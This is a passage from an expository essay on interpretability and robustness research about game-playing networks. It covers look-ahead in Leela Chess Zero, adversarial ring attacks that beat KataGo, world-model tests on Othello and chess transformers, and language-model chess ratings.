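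Many directions would meet this requirement by accident, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which didn't yet choose the right moves, on positions that strongly expressed the direction. They kept the concept only if this version improved on other positions of the same kind. The second filter tested for novelty. They compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and discarded directions that the human games could account for just as well.

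They then tested the remaining concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This is an unusual case of the transfer condition, because what AlphaZero learned helped people choose moves. Studying examples of the directions should not have helped anyone with new positions if the directions were meaningless, so the result suggests that the concepts are more than convenient labels researchers attached to the activations.

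But four grandmasters are too few to support a firm conclusion. If studying the lines had no effect, and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one out of 16 such experiments. The puzzle sets were also small. In a set of 12, for instance, one lucky guess raises a player's score by about eight percentage points.

The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied something else, such as AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. The players may have improved partly because they got used to the type of puzzle or learned to expect unusual moves. The correct answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's choice, so a higher score means closer agreement with AlphaZero, which is probably the same as better chess. AlphaZero supplied only moves and lines, without reasons, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves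 what idea the examples had in common.

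## Do networks trained to predict moves search internally?

King safety and the other concepts found in AlphaZero describe the current position. Chess players also consider positions that could arise later, and a network might do something similar while computing its output. If so, "without search" describes only the program around the network, and the distinction between knowing a good move and searching for one is weaker.

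Searching requires more than looking ahead. A player looks ahead by following one possible continuation and letting its outcome influence the present move. To search, the player must also follow other continuations and compare where they lead. Someone who spots a forced checkmate may have looked ahead without searching.

### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it stores on a particular square.

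Many positions don't need look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network assigned each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela assigned each at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

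In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook's checkmate two plies later.

### Three tests on Leela

The first test, activation patching, checks which squares hold information that the network needs. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that hardly affected the weak network, because these should affect only a system that detects the tactic. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.

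They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third ply's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Among squares that were neither altered nor the destination of the first or third ply, replacing the activations on the most damaging square in each position lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

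The second test concerns attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Each of Leela's 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, and each entry sets how much information one square receives from the other. In a head called L12H12, the first ply's destination often receives information from the third ply's destination, as g6 would from h4. When Jenner and colleagues set the entry for that pair of squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

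They also found heads that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the example, the rook heads might compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they used puzzles with longer lines. They blocked information from leaving the third ply's destination square through the heads for the piece that would move there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

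The third test was a probe that predicts where the third ply will end. It gives each square *y* the score

(*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁)

where *h*ᵧ is the list of activations on square *y*, *h*₁ is the list on the first ply's destination, and training sets the matrices *U* and *V*. The square with the highest score is the prediction. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

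The probe shows that the activations contain the future move, and the interventions show that the network uses information from that square. But the results apply to unusual positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, and in those puzzles L12H12's single entry mattered less than its other entries combined.

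### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves. The fifth ply's destination mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the third ply's destination, and hardly mattered when the opponent's fourth ply went to the same square as the fifth. The third ply followed much the same pattern, and attention head L12H12 also carried information back from later plies. This suggests that the network has learned something about capture sequences that applies at more than one point in a line.

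The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. The probe for the seventh ply was only slightly more accurate than the same probe on a random network, and interventions on the corresponding square had small effects. So "seven moves ahead" is the furthest that Cruz could detect any trace of look-ahead, not a depth at which Leela calculates reliably.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. This required puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and had a clear favourite at each later ply. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the requirements. Disturbing the third ply's destination square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela therefore seems to take account of where both moves lead.

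This is closer to search, but the two probabilities are not independent. All the move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one candidate's score makes the others more likely. The network could evaluate each line separately and compare them only in the final step, which converts scores into probabilities. That would still be a simple search over very few lines.

Minimax also requires comparing the opponent's possible replies and assuming the opponent will choose the best one. Neither study tested this, because both used positions with one obvious reply. Interventions on the squares of the opponent's moves had little effect, though Cruz's probes could decode those moves from the activations. Jenner and colleagues say they tested for look-ahead along a single line, not for search.

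### The case for stored patterns

In a LessWrong post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) suggested that Leela may instead have learned patterns that span several moves. One such pattern might combine a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that must capture it, a rook that can reach h4, and a king with no escape. A network that recognises this pattern needs information about h4, so it could pass all three of Jenner and colleagues' tests without working through the moves.

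The two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar positions. A procedure for following moves should still work there, while a stored pattern helps only if the network has seen enough similar cases. To look for a difference, p.b. collected puzzles composed by people, which often contain arrangements that rarely occur in games. Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 puzzles that had exactly one.

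p.b. expected that if Leela were calculating the mates, it would do worse on longer ones and estimate a near-certain win when it found the right move. Instead, Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% in those it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell almost to zero even when Leela chose the winning move.

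The comparison by length is weak evidence because, as p.b. points out, composers may give short problems more surprising first moves. The low estimates are harder to dismiss. One reply is that these problems were too difficult and Leela often chose the right move because it looked natural. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to remove puzzles with natural-looking solutions, but p.b. had not. If so, Leela rarely calculates in strange, difficult positions but may still look ahead in ordinary ones.

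In the post, p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation is not a substantial part of Leela's strength. This goes further than the evidence, which p.b. accepts would also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead. Cruz also could not decide between planning and sophisticated pattern matching.

A better test might be to retrain Leela briefly on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A general ability to follow moves should carry over to helpmates, while patterns for beating an opponent should help much less. This idea comes from p.b., who warns that the result would probably be hard to interpret.

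### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence of internal planning is stronger for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jenner and colleagues mention two groups who found look-ahead in these networks.

Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a search program. They used probes on the network's internal representations to read the routes that the player and the boxes would later take. When they changed these representations, the network's later moves changed to match. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, which they compared to a search from both ends.

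Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this process to individual weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). Some weights extend a planned route by one square at a time. If the route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. This resembles a search program backing out of a dead end. Nobody has described a mechanism in Leela in such detail.

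The Sokoban networks are also recurrent: they run the same layers repeatedly and keep their activations from one move to the next. Extra runs before the first move help them solve more puzzles, as we would expect if they used those runs to plan. Leela's network runs each of its 15 layers only once, so it can't do more computation on a difficult position unless a search program calls it again. But Sokoban has no opponent, so its networks never have to predict another player's replies.

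### Solutions that Leela overrides

Even if a network does look ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) tested what the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations through the network's usual final step. The early answers were weak but meaningful. The policy's rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 after the last.

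In some puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability in an intermediate layer but lost its lead in later layers. In one, Black can force checkmate in two by giving up the queen on b1, after which White recaptures and a rook mates on a1. The queen sacrifice had a probability of 57.0% in the second-last layer, compared with 8.9% for a pawn move to b5. In the final output, the sacrifice had 36.0% and the pawn move 36.1%, so the network would play the pawn move. Stockfish evaluates the resulting position as about four pawns in White's favour. The drop was larger in another puzzle, where a winning rook sacrifice fell from 88% in layer 10 to 12% in the final output.

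Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% after the first move was played.

Because there are so many layers to read, a few correct answers could appear by chance. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar but mostly weaker results. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The single entry in L12H12 again had a large effect in some puzzles.

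They then checked whether the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the network ranked the correct move first in the second-last layer. Setting the L12H12 entry to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries instead. Also cutting a corresponding entry in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds, since the information may take other paths. The results show that look-ahead produced many of the intermediate solutions, but not how the network found the rest.

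### The evaluation before and after the move

The value output seems at first to show that Leela recognised the win all along. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. But to get this figure, Sandmann and colleagues made each move on the board and ran the network again on the new position. This is the one-ply lookup that also strengthens other learned predictors. When the network received the puzzle position itself, its value output didn't indicate a win:

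| Average | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, at the puzzle position | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Chance of losing, at the puzzle position | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Chance of winning, after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The low estimate of 21.6% has a simple explanation. The value output predicts the result of a game that the system itself will play, including its mistakes. A position's value should therefore equal the average of the values after each move, weighted by how likely the system is to play it:

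*V*(*s*) = Σ π(*m*) *V*(*s*, *m*)

Here π(*m*) is the policy's probability for move *m*, and *V*(*s*, *m*) is the value for the same player after that move. In the forgotten puzzles, the policy assigns the correct move a probability of 16.9% on average. The chance of winning after that move is about 75.7%, so it contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves contribute about 10, for a total of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly.

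This weakens p.b.'s argument from low estimates, because a network can represent a winning line and still give a low chance of winning if it is unlikely to play the first move. The table shows a difference of about 41 points between solved and forgotten puzzles, whereas p.b. found about 10 between solved and unsolved mates. The failures are of different kinds, but Leela's evaluation seems to follow its choice of move more closely in puzzles from ordinary games.

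### Steering against safe play

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3%, Leela prefers a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's last layers put too much weight on safety. They used the handwritten evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats. In ordinary positions, later layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own side and less on attacking.

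To test whether this preference causes the override, they changed it directly. From positions in games between chess programs, they calculated a direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed the second-last layer's activations in the opposite direction, choosing the strength of the push using another set of 10,000 puzzles. With that setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were in both sets.

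With the change, the network solved 519 of the 10,000 puzzles that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random directions helped much less, so the gain can't be explained by disturbing the network in just any way. But the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover solutions that a layer had already found. It probably makes the network more inclined to sacrifice in general, which helps because so many puzzles require a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues didn't report whether the altered network plays better in whole games.

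In ordinary chess, the last layer adds about 600 rating points. Its preference for safety seems to be a useful rule that the network also applies in positions where it doesn't work. Training would have corrected this if such positions had come up often enough. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits.

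Search also corrects the habit during play. Leela's normal engine finds the first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. The engine can do this because the network evaluates the position well once the sacrifice has been played.

### Does Leela know the mate it doesn't play?

There is a good case that the network often knows the mating line under the representation condition. In most forgotten puzzles, researchers can read the third ply from its activations, and changing what it stores on that ply's destination square affects its output. It is less clear that the network knows the line ends in mate, since it could represent the right moves without representing that they win. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, its value output gave Black an 8.3% chance of winning and an 81.1% chance of losing.

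Under the use condition, whether the network knows a mate it overlooks depends on how much use we require, since Herrmann and Levinstein treat use as a matter of degree. In another overlooked mate in two, setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was using information about the line, but not enough to play it. If use means that the information must decide the move, the network doesn't know the mate. Newell's principle of rationality implies the same, because an agent that wants to win and knows a winning move would select it.

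People can be in a similar state. A player may notice a queen sacrifice, feel uneasy about it and push a pawn instead. Afterwards she can truthfully say that she saw the move, but she knew it was mate only if she had followed the line to the end. The experiments on Leela don't show whether the network had done so in any single puzzle. They do show that playing the queen sacrifice for it is enough to raise its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 8.3% to 99.3%.

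## Where does the apparent knowledge of these systems break down?

When Leela overlooks a winning sacrifice, its evaluation usually recovers as soon as someone plays the move. In Go, a program far stronger than any person can misjudge the same group of stones for most of a game, and an opponent who knows this can beat it repeatedly. Such failures test whether a system meets the robustness condition, which requires it to still get nearby cases right.

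### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it surrounds two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

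In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Much like AlphaZero, KataGo uses a network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The trained program, which they call an adversary, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the last empty points next to it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

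People can see the danger by counting the empty points around the ring. The adversary scored 97.3% against a superhuman version of KataGo, which would put it about 620 points above that version by the Elo formula. But it is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs, so no single scale of strength fits these results.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier adversary used a simpler trick. It got KataGo to pass too soon and lose on points, but a handwritten rule about passing stopped this completely.

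The ring attack doesn't depend on a special sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other strong Go programs.

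### Why more search doesn't reliably help

Search is measured in visits, and each simulation counts as one. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
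| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With fifty games, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points each way, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance, so search helps but doesn't make KataGo safe.

Tree search can only correct a network's mistake by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. In the puzzles where Leela overlooks a winning sacrifice, such a position is usually one ply away, so search nearly always finds the right move. In the ring positions, the network may keep giving the wrong evaluation until the capture is imminent. If the capture is 20 plies away, every simulation that stops earlier adds another incorrect 99% evaluation to the averages, so a larger search repeats the mistake more often.

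The policy network makes the problem worse because it steers the simulations. If it treats the ring as safe, it gives low probabilities to the adversary's moves around the ring. Suppose it gives each of the adversary's ten moves in the line a probability of 20%, and KataGo's replies are all forced. If the simulations followed these probabilities, only about one in 10 million (5^10) would reach the capture. A real search needs fewer simulations, because it also tries neglected moves and shifts away from moves that turn out badly. But by the time the capture is close enough for the search to find, it may be too late to save the ring.

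A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, similarly suggests that later attacks delay the collapse so that it lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Stockfish had the same difficulty with Leela's fortress.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

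Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer instead, which can connect distant points directly. New ring attacks beat every version:

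| Version attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In *Beyond the Board*, more search lowered one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The 56% figure comes from a different adversary and a different network, so comparing it with the 65% doesn't show the effect of search.

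The defences made attacks harder. The network that had been through nine rounds won most of its games against every earlier adversary when it had at least 16 visits. A new adversary won 81% of its games against that network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each defence worked much better against old attacks than against new ones.

KataGo has weaknesses besides rings. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with what Tseng and colleagues call a gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

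*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, a newer design that uses a transformer to process information from the whole board. It reports that ResTNet is better at judging whether rings are alive. The test included 720 games against the original adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings. But that adversary is fixed, and KataGo had also learned to beat it. An adversary trained against ResTNet itself would be a harder test.

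Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays itself plays an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and the games contain nothing to correct the mistake.

### Same position, same continuations

Judging a Go group is difficult, so it is hard to say exactly what KataGo should have known. Networks that learn from lists of moves allow a stricter test, because the rules determine which moves are legal. Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but the network could still lose track of the board after an unusual sequence of moves.

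Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking one predicted move at a time can miss such errors. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into columns until the board is full. A small board has two columns, left (L) and right (R), that hold three discs each. Whether a move is legal depends only on how many discs each column contains.

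A model that ignores the board and always gives L and R a probability of one half makes only legal moves until one of the columns is full. With seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, its next move would be legal in more than 99% of positions, although it knows nothing about the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same position, such as LR and RL, which both leave one disc in each column. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after each. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different positions, such as L and R. Every continuation of one or two moves is legal in both positions. The difference appears only at the third move, because LLL is legal after R but overfills the left column after L.

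Ten continuations are legal after R, but after L their last move is illegal: LLL, three with one R among the first moves, and six with two. If a model allows four of them after R but not after L, its recall is 0.4. Precision falls when the model treats two positions differently although they are equivalent under the rules. The model that ignores the board passes the compression test, because it treats all positions alike, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A model that memorised the order of the moves might fail the compression test but have high recall on the distinction test.

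Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT, counting a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games between people | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game version's local rules therefore together form an almost exact model of Othello. The other version fails badly, but the 1% threshold may exaggerate its failure. It learned to predict what good players do, so it may give a legal move a probability below 1% because the move is bad.

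A second experiment avoids this problem by using only the model's preferred moves. Vafa and colleagues let each version play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both versions finished every game without an illegal move. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the version trained on random games still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, while the version trained on games between people finished only 5%.

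Transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan showed the same fragility. One found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A transformer trained on random walks through the streets was much less affected, which again suggests that varied training data helps a model learn the rules more than expert data does.

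### Learning a new task from a few examples

A system with a good model of a domain should also be able to use it for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes that read activations, this one trains the network on a small new task and examines how it generalises. (An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way and not another when the examples allow both.)

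For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a few games with these labels. The network can't work out the label of a board it hasn't seen, so accuracy doesn't matter. But if it generalises in terms of boards, it should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same board, and it should often give different answers for different boards. They repeated this with many sets of labels and scored both tendencies, with 1 as the best score:

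| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Earlier training on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training to predict Othello moves didn't improve the transformer's score on the first measure and lowered its score on the second. In four other types of network, this training raised the first score but lowered the second. The trained networks seem to treat boards as the same when they should distinguish them.

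Models trained on Othello tend to treat different boards as the same if they have the same legal moves. For example, two boards may differ in the colour of one disc but allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often contained errors but still implied the correct legal moves. This fits the earlier finding that Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board correctly.

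These results don't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network may use the board to predict moves without relying on it when learning something else. Labelling boards at random is an odd task, but networks that did better on the probe also learned more natural tasks better, such as predicting which player has more discs.

The main example in the paper comes from physics. A transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and did so almost perfectly. Its training data followed Newton's law of gravitation,

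*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer to predict the size of this force and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)).

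Part of this failure was to be expected, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could learn almost nothing about that mass from the positions. But the distance was available to the network, and three of the five formulas still don't contain it. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could apply to forces.

### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

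Random detours expose a model's errors only by chance. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for errors directly in chess. They call a model sound if it never produces an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. Their adversary plays White and, in each position, chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

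They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games, using four training methods, and none of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being legal, a model that makes 70 moves per game will make an illegal one in about 7% of games. The adversary forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games.

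In Othello, Vafa and colleagues used an adversary that plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This attack succeeded in only 51.6% of games against the same chess model, so Othello-GPT's near-perfect record against such detours doesn't show that it would withstand a stronger attack.

A model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed much safer, but only in familiar positions. The games in the table began with different numbers of moves before the adversary took over:

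| Opening moves, both sides together | Games with a forced illegal move |
|---|---|
| 10, from a game in the training data | about 39% |
| 20, random | 67% |
| 40, random | 79% |
| 60, random | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model usually makes legal moves because it predicts good ones, which keep the game close to those in its training data. Many of the other models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data. Game length should not affect a model that works from the board alone.

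The researchers also tried to mislead a linear probe that read the board from the last layer. This made the Lichess model play an illegal move in about 6% of games, compared with 11% when they played random moves. Even when it worked, the model's move was usually illegal on the board that the probe read out. The researchers conclude that this board has little influence on the model's moves.

This conclusion may apply only to the last layer, because Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network used its board representation only in earlier layers, and Karvonen's interventions changed a chess network's moves. Still, the newer result shows that a network can play an illegal move even when it contains the information that the move is illegal.

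### A missing concept or a gap?

Tseng and colleagues write that strong Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. If so, KataGo may lack the concept of a living group and instead detect some other property that nearly always coincides with being alive in self-play games.

Alternatively, KataGo may have the concept but misapply it to one rare kind of group. Human experts also sometimes fail to apply concepts they know. Kasparov knew what perpetual check was, but he resigned a drawn game against Deep Blue because he missed one. Balogh and Jelasity similarly describe the weak regions of their chess models as "gaps in the model's knowledge".

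The comparison with experts is a little unfair to KataGo, because the ring adversary could query KataGo's network about any position and was trained for the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor. Nobody can study a grandmaster's brain this way, so we don't know how many gaps the same method would find in people.

But people can repair this gap easily. A novice who hears about the ring attack can defend against all its versions, whereas KataGo trained on many ring positions and then lost to slightly different ones. If KataGo had a general concept of a living group and had only overlooked an exception, we would expect the training to work on those positions too. The retraining results therefore suggest that its concept is missing, or at least much narrower than a person's. The evidence is more mixed for the chess models. They made fewer errors when trained on more games and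 more errors in unfamiliar positions, as we would expect if their knowledge only had gaps. But their sudden failures after 150 moves suggest a more serious problem than gaps, because the length of a game doesn't change how the pieces move.

The choice between these descriptions affects what KataGo knows even when it is right, because the safety condition also counts errors that the same method could easily make on similar questions. Suppose KataGo judges all groups by a substitute for being alive. Its correct judgements about ordinary groups are safe in ordinary games, where dangerous rings almost never occur. Against an opponent who builds rings, even its correct judgements aren't knowledge, just as Goldman's driver, surrounded by painted barn fronts, doesn't know that the one real barn he sees is a barn.

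If KataGo instead has a sound method for judging ordinary groups and a separate flaw in how it judges rings, then its judgements about ordinary groups are safe against any opponent, and only those about rings fail the condition.

Researchers could look inside the network to find out whether KataGo judges rings and ordinary groups by the same method. Wang and colleagues compared its activations in two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring. They were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) differed sharply. Retraining on rings changed the same channels in a similar way. The next step would be to alter these channels in positions without rings. If KataGo then misjudges ordinary groups as well, it probably uses one method for both. If only its judgement of rings changes, it more likely has a separate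 method for rings, and the fault is there.

Researchers could also get evidence by retraining the network on rings of one size and shape and testing it on others. They could sort the chess models' illegal moves by the rule each one breaks. If nearly all of these moves expose the king to check in unfamiliar positions, the models have a specific gap. If the models also move pieces that are no longer on the board, they can't reliably keep track of the game.

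## Can a language model know chess if it explains it badly or plays it badly?

KataGo outputs only moves and numbers, so it cannot explain why it misjudged a ring of stones as safe. A general language model, such as GPT or Gemini, can play a move, state a principle and give a reason for its choice. Researchers can test these abilities separately, and a model that does well on one often does badly on another.

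### How well do language models play?

The most recent ratings come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard that includes models released up to November 2026. The models play each other and programs of known strength. Each model is given the position and the moves so far. It gets one more try after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The setting in brackets shows how much the model reasons in writing before it answers.

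| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
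| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

The site estimates that the top rating corresponds to about 2130 in over-the-board chess, the level of a strong club player. The intervals are wide, and other tests give different figures. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its leaderboard rating, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points above its leaderboard rating.

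Chess strength also doesn't follow general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before it answers, has a higher chess rating than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated −500. The Instruct version may play better because it was built to continue text, and a game record is text.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) tested over 50 models and reported much worse results. Each model first played 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, the model could get the current board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid action, and the game was a draw after 100 moves. The study recorded game results, invalid actions, and blunders, which it defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

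Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions, although they could have asked for the legal moves. Qwen2.5-Max followed the instructions but drew 29 of its 30 games, mostly because it couldn't checkmate an opponent that moved at random within 100 moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and o3 at medium effort won every game. The best models then played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 at low effort earned the highest rating, 758, only slightly above that of the average player on chess.com.

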